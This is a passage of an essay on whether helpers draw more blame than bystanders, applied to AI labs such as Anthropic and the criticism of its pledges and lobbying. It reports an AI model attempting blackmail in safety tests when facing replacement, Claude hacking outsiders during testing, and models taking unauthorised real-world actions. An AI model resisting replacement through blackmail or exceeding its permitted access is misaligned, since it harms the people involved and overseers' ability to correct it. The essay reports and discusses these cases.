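Zvi also argues that people blame bystanders too little. Psychologists have studied a related tendency, called omission bias, to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (2012) describes a test in which experimenters wrote pairs of stories where someone breaks a moral rule either by acting or by failing to act, and asked people how serious the offence was. They left out moral dilemmas and described only what an onlooker could see, so that participants would not be reacting to a difficult choice or a stated motive. A pair might contrast a man who hands a colleague the wrong pills with one who sees her pick up the wrong pills and says nothing.

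According to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments* (2025), people think that causing harm directly is worse and more blameworthy than passively allowing it. Games in which people can lose money provide similar evidence. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior* describes one by Coffman, in which a player could take money from another person or get a go-between to do it. The go-between had no choice, so the victim ended up with the same amount either way, but outsiders punished players more for taking the money themselves. In a game by Cox and colleagues, people were less likely to punish a selfish choice if it was already the status quo.

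Coffman's result gives some support to the idea that contact with a problem brings blame, because the player who kept his distance was punished less for the same outcome. But both players were taking someone else's money. Omission bias can explain why people are lenient with a bystander who lets harm happen, but it gives no reason to expect them to be harsh with a partial helper who prevents some of it.

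### What people do about the blame

Helpers may carry on despite being blamed. New York completed the Homebase trial despite criticism that it treated people like guinea pigs and lab rats. The outcome was worse for Daniel Pallotta, whose case Newman and Cain describe. His for-profit company organised fund-raising events for causes such as AIDS and breast cancer research, and raised more than $305 million in nine years. Pallotta earned nearly $400,000 a year. When the public found out that he was running a business and how much he earned, there was an outcry, and the company soon collapsed. Pallotta reported that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

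If his figures are right and the outcry caused the fall, the criticism cost that cause $60 million in a year. But this is a single case, and some critics may have objected to the size of his salary rather than to profiting from charity. Unlike Dhyani's case, it also doesn't show someone afraid to get involved, because Pallotta had been raising money for years before the criticism apparently drove his company out.

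Newman and Cain based an experiment on the case, asking 93 adults to imagine choosing someone to run a fund-raising drive. A promoter called Daniel P. charged 5 per cent of what he raised, and a rival charged a flat $10,000 but often raised less. In one choice, Daniel would raise $1.1 million and keep $55,000, while the rival would raise $1 million. Participants who imagined running a charity were willing to give up an average of $173,470 to avoid hiring Daniel. Those who imagined running a corporation and raising money from investors would give up $59,090.

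Nobody in this experiment lost real money, but it suggests how blame could reduce help without frightening helpers. If charities prefer to hire someone who earns less, even when he also raises less, people like Daniel will find other work.

Researchers have also looked for omission bias in people's own choices. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior* compared active with passive generosity in the laboratory and found no such effect in participants' choices. The result might be different when people expect someone to judge them. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, whose work the same paper discusses, ran a game in which players could get a selfish and wasteful outcome by doing nothing. They did so more often when another person could punish them.

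These players changed their behaviour and accepted some waste, apparently to avoid blame. This supports Zvi's idea that people retreat into inaction when they expect to be punished for what they do. But the game doesn't show generous people becoming less generous. Some of the players may have intended to be selfish all along and found a less conspicuous way to do it.

People can often avoid blame by disclosing less, even if they help just as much. Participants rated Gap's morality 7.12 when they read about its donation and 5.93 when they also read about its profit. A company that cared only about its rating could donate the same amount and leave out the profit. It could also disclose the profit and remind people that it didn't have to donate, which worked almost as well.

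Trials raise the same problem. Meyer told Nautilus, in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that without trials we would have to rely on the intuitions of people who happen to run a company or a hospital. Her worry makes sense if public disapproval leads these people to cancel their trials. But a website can often run a trial without its users noticing, and its managers may respond to disapproval by not disclosing the trial. The participants' ratings can't show whether managers cancel trials or keep quiet about them.

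Some companies keep their climate targets quiet to avoid criticism, which is known as greenhushing. Researchers who count only announcements can't tell whether a quiet company is still cutting its emissions as planned or has used the silence to abandon the plan. To find out whether blame deters help, they would have to compare the emissions of companies that had been through a wave of criticism with those of similar companies that hadn't. Silence can do some damage even when a company keeps to its plan, because outsiders can't hold it to a target they don't know about.

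## The argument applied to effective altruism and AI labs

Critics of effective altruism also disagree with its defenders about how to count the harm that helpers do. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a 2024 Wired article, the philosopher Leif Wenar accused the movement's donors and charity evaluators of advertising the lives they save while ignoring the people their aid hurts. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, replied that a list of harms shows little until someone weighs it against the benefits, and that the evaluator GiveWell tries to do so.

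A donor whose aid hurts somebody has contributed to the harm, so Wenar was not blaming donors merely for engaging with a problem. Like the nurse whose patients caught flu, that donor may owe the injured person an explanation and still have been right to help.

One can defend AI labs in a similar way, though this use of Dhyani's idea is an interpretation:

1. Safety-focused labs draw more blame than rivals that do the same things.
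2. They behave no worse than those rivals.
3. The extra blame discourages safety research, openness about danger, or careful people from joining a lab.
4. So the extra blame does harm.

The conclusion could be true and still not be a reason to stop, because blame may also push labs to behave better.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is the best-known safety-focused lab. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build recursively self-improving AI, or AI that builds better AI, even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say that Anthropic uses its "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied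 for rules that suit itself.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. As Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the centre added that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

The signatories have little else in common. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, three Fields medallists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that these people "disagree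 on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that believes its own dominance is for the greater good. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the number of signatories had passed 1,000 by 24 November.

The statement's introduction explains why it names only one company. Anthropic's rivals are in the race too, but Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. On this account, its extra offence is misleading people rather than being involved with the problem. Similarly, a builder who advertises safe scaffolding but puts up the same rickety poles as everyone else endangers his workers as the other builders do, but he also deceives the workers who chose him because they wanted to be safe.

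The comparison is less damaging if his scaffolding is better than other people's but still not safe. Anthropic tends to defend itself in relative terms. After a researcher resigned in September, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The signatories apply an absolute standard when they say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Both could be right. The charge of deception would then depend on whether investors and employees thought Anthropic was promising to be safe or only to be more careful than its competitors.

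### Whether rivals escape blame

The MisAnthropic Statement shows that some people single out a safety-focused lab, but not that its rivals generally escape harsh criticism. Two of the signatories, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, are the chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute had already graded eight companies harshly in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest grade, and Google DeepMind got a C. None of the other five, which included Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, scored above a D.

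Those grades give some support to the claim that Anthropic behaves no worse than its rivals, but they are a year old and were given before Anthropic changed its pledges in February.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, noted that Anthropic had largely avoided the public rebukes that departing researchers gave OpenAI. 404 Media reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and attacked labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", apparently a reference to xAI.

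Anthropic also attracts criticism that has little to do with safety. In Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), critics doubt that Anthropic can fairly complain about Chinese labs training cheap models on Claude's outputs, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The critics are accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, and a company that said less about responsible conduct would be less exposed to that accusation.

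Some campaigners deliberately give Anthropic special attention. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, explains her reasons in *Anthropic delenda est*, a title adapted from the Roman demand that Carthage be destroyed. She considers every company that is trying to build superintelligence evil. In her view, Anthropic does the same harm as the others but also makes the industry harder to oppose, because people hesitate to condemn it when it seems to include a good company. She also argues that if campaigners brought down only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, Anthropic would win the race.

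Elmore offers no evidence of how many people think this way about the industry, though a poll could measure this. If she is right, being more careful than its rivals could make a lab more harmful, because its good reputation would protect them all. This is close to what Dhyani complained about, since the lab's better conduct becomes part of the case against it. But Elmore would say the harm comes from the reputation, and that Anthropic could end the harm by supporting a halt.

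Another critic, awestover, came to regret this approach. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* advises people who insist on advancing AI capabilities, and won't move to safety or leave the field, to do it at Anthropic, with DeepMind as the second choice, citing a better safety culture and a willingness to spend money to show concern. The advice compares Anthropic with other labs, so anyone who compares Anthropic with having no labs at all will find it irrelevant.

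### Compared with what?

Dhyani argues that a helper should not be blamed more than a bystander. OpenAI and xAI are not bystanders, so Anthropic could be no worse than they are and still deserve blame. If all three contribute to the problem, they may all deserve blame, and the fact that Anthropic is criticised more could be a reason to criticise its rivals more.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character, feels worse about the world without Anthropic than the world with it. He concedes that the company adds to the race, speeds up development and contributes to risky uses of AI, but thinks the useful things it is well placed to do probably outweigh these harms. A leading lab can, for example, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He is less sure of the overall balance than he would like to be.

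The two sides disagree about what to compare a safety-focused lab with. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 20 per cent if the lab had never existed. The lab's research lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, but its products make rivals hurry, which adds 2 points and leaves the risk at 18 per cent. The lab has helped compared with no lab. But if the same researchers could have done the same work without selling advanced models, the risk would have been 16 per cent, and the lab looks reckless by comparison.

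Defenders reply that the researchers could not have done the same work elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows it can build the technology responsibly and so raises the standard for its competitors. He says the pressure on competitors is much greater when that company is at the frontier. If outside research would have reduced the risk by only 1 percentage point, the risk without the lab's products would be 19 per cent and the lab is the better choice. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who expect safety research to achieve little will reach a different estimate from Amodei's.

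In the water main example, the contributor's customers gained while his neighbours paid for the broken drain. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so with AI labs the same people bear the extra risk and benefit from the research. If a lab lowered the total risk, most of them would be safer. But the non-worseness claim also requires their consent, which they never gave. Carlsmith objects to his own employer's position on these grounds. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person.

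He also believes the only good excuse for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may do it anyway. Elmore accuses Anthropic of applying this excuse selectively, by imagining a less responsible company in its place and never asking what it could do to stop superintelligence from being built. If a company worth over a trillion dollars closed because it feared causing human extinction, governments might take the danger much more seriously, or its rivals might just hire its staff and carry on. No leading lab has tried closing for this reason. Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own today, but he can imagine a time when it should leave the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

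### Nathan Calvin's list

A lab that breaks a promise can be blamed in a way that rivals who never made the promise can't. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, asked what Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Several items describe what any ambitious AI company does. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these activities were ordinary business and came before his public call to slow the pace at the frontier. His answer supports the claim that Anthropic behaves no worse than its rivals, but it is a weaker reply to critics who say Anthropic had claimed to be different.

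Calvin's complaint about pledges concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for when it will strengthen safeguards or slow down. The third version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risk is under control. Calvin added that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, one that has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

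A company gives up flexibility when it makes a promise. Any employees who joined because of the old policy, and any officials who felt less need for a law because of it, relied on Anthropic much as the shelter relied on the business that had promised to pay for its heating. They have a complaint against Anthropic that they don't have against a lab that never promised to pause. Anthropic could still have been right to change the policy, if a unilateral pause would only have put it behind less careful competitors. In that case it owed those people a plain announcement and a good explanation, so the word "quietly" in the statement is a serious part of the charge.

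Blaming labs for breaking safety pledges creates a bad incentive, because the simplest way for a lab to avoid breaking a pledge is never to make one. Companies can likewise escape criticism of their climate targets by not announcing any. Critics could reduce the problem by also blaming labs that refuse to promise anything.

Calvin's other complaints were about politics. After Claude hacked outsiders during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked back the letter. Anthropic had also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and shared a draft federal bill that would override much state law on AI. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled these matters better.

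The draft bill is the best evidence for the charge of self-serving lobbying, but it is mixed evidence. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company wanted to override state law only in exchange for a strong national standard and would revise the wording. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the government should instead be able to take a model down first and let the company challenge the order afterwards, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first, though he also described the bill as stronger in some ways than a rival proposal.

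Amodei gave his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill. The company had delayed a model called Mythos, put strict biological safeguards on its products, supported limits on chip exports and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic's own endorsement said the law would "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers already followed, so the sacrifice in supporting it was more political than practical.

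Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had significant downsides, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them. Amodei believes his list far outweighs Calvin's. That may be true if the question is whether Anthropic does more good than harm, but it doesn't answer the complaint about pledges, because supporting a good law doesn't release a company from a promise it made to somebody else.

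### Whether the blame puts anyone off

Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 is a good test of whether blame discourages openness. In May 2025 the company published the results of the model's safety tests. In one fictional scenario, the model read emails revealing that engineers were about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had left it little choice except to accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer. Even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, the model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs.

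The BBC and TechCrunch both put the blackmail in their headlines. Readers could easily have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous, when Anthropic had tested for the behaviour and reported it. The company's openness had attracted the alarming headlines, as defenders of the labs would predict, but it responded by publishing more. A month later, it released tests of 16 models from several developers, and found that models from OpenAI, Google and xAI would also resort to blackmail.

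In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics accused the company of helping to bring the ban on itself with its warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times analysis of statements made that year by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI.

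Axios instead attributes the restrictions to a dispute over how serious a security flaw was. The restrictions kept the models offline for nearly three weeks. If the warnings did contribute, other companies have learned that talking about danger can get their models restricted. Anthropic continued to speak out. Amodei later published two essays calling for a slower pace, and the second described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*.

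Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size were not harshly criticised nearly every day, and that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". A chief executive has good reasons to be gracious a month before selling shares to the public, so his remark is weak evidence of how criticism affects the company. The sale does show that the blame didn't frighten off investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the MisAnthropic Statement appeared, in what Hiscott and Hendrycks describe as the largest initial public offering ever.

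Criticism might still frighten off staff. Carlsmith knew the main objections when he joined Anthropic, and answered them at length. He worried that his presence would make the company look more trustworthy than it was, that a salary and shares would bias him, and that Anthropic was already taking too much of the field's safety talent. These objections seem to have affected how he joined. He agreed with the company that he could write freely about most subjects without its approval, planned his finances so that he could afford to leave, and explained publicly which of its views he did not share. If more people responded this way, criticism would make safety researchers more independent without reducing their number.

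One of Carlsmith's remarks does support the defenders. The public scrutinises what people say about AI differently once they work for an AI company, and he thought this could discourage them from speaking about a subject at all. He also chose to join, while people who stayed away to avoid being called hypocrites have had little reason to publish anything about it. Public statements will therefore tend to understate how many people the fear of blame has deterred.

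Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He also thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He left because he largely agreed with the outsiders who blamed the labs, and nothing in his stated reasons suggests that the blame itself drove him away. He urged other researchers to think about whether to continue.

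Two of his colleagues publicly backed parts of his account while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The episode also shows that criticism can help draw public attention to AI risk. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of attention in the days after the resignation, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Hendrycks himself campaigns on these risks. The resignation was also not the only cause of the surge, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI had recently taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

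### Mowshowitz's view of the labs

Although Mowshowitz took up Dhyani's complaint, he is among Anthropic's more persistent critics. In early 2024, he said in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* that taking a safety job at a lab was reasonable if the applicant had checked that the work was really about safety and would not end up making models more capable. He thought people could also consider a job at Anthropic in particular, if they first investigated the company and were willing to "walk out the door immediately" when asked to do something harmful.

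He was much harsher about people who share his fears but take jobs advancing AI capabilities at OpenAI or DeepMind, hoping to gain influence or experience. He called this position "indefensible and insane", but said that people who do such work are not necessarily bad, because they may have different beliefs about the danger. He also doubted that people could trust themselves to stay the same, and thought few would still have their original principles after three years at such a company. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought the answer was less obvious and said that people whose judgement he respected were "all across the map".

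Mowshowitz judges a job by what the work does, which is a different standard from the one Dhyani attacked. He can approve of one person's job and not another's, even if both work in the same building and are equally close to the problem. His standard is hard to apply when research on making models safer also makes them more useful, and so easier to sell.

By October 2026 he had a mixed opinion of the company as a whole. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he credits it with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks which of these matters more depends on how hard the problem is. If careful people with good operations can make advanced AI safe, Anthropic has a fair chance of fixing its somewhat untidy operations. If the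 problem is much harder than that, "things look rather grim for everyone", including the people who chose the most careful lab.
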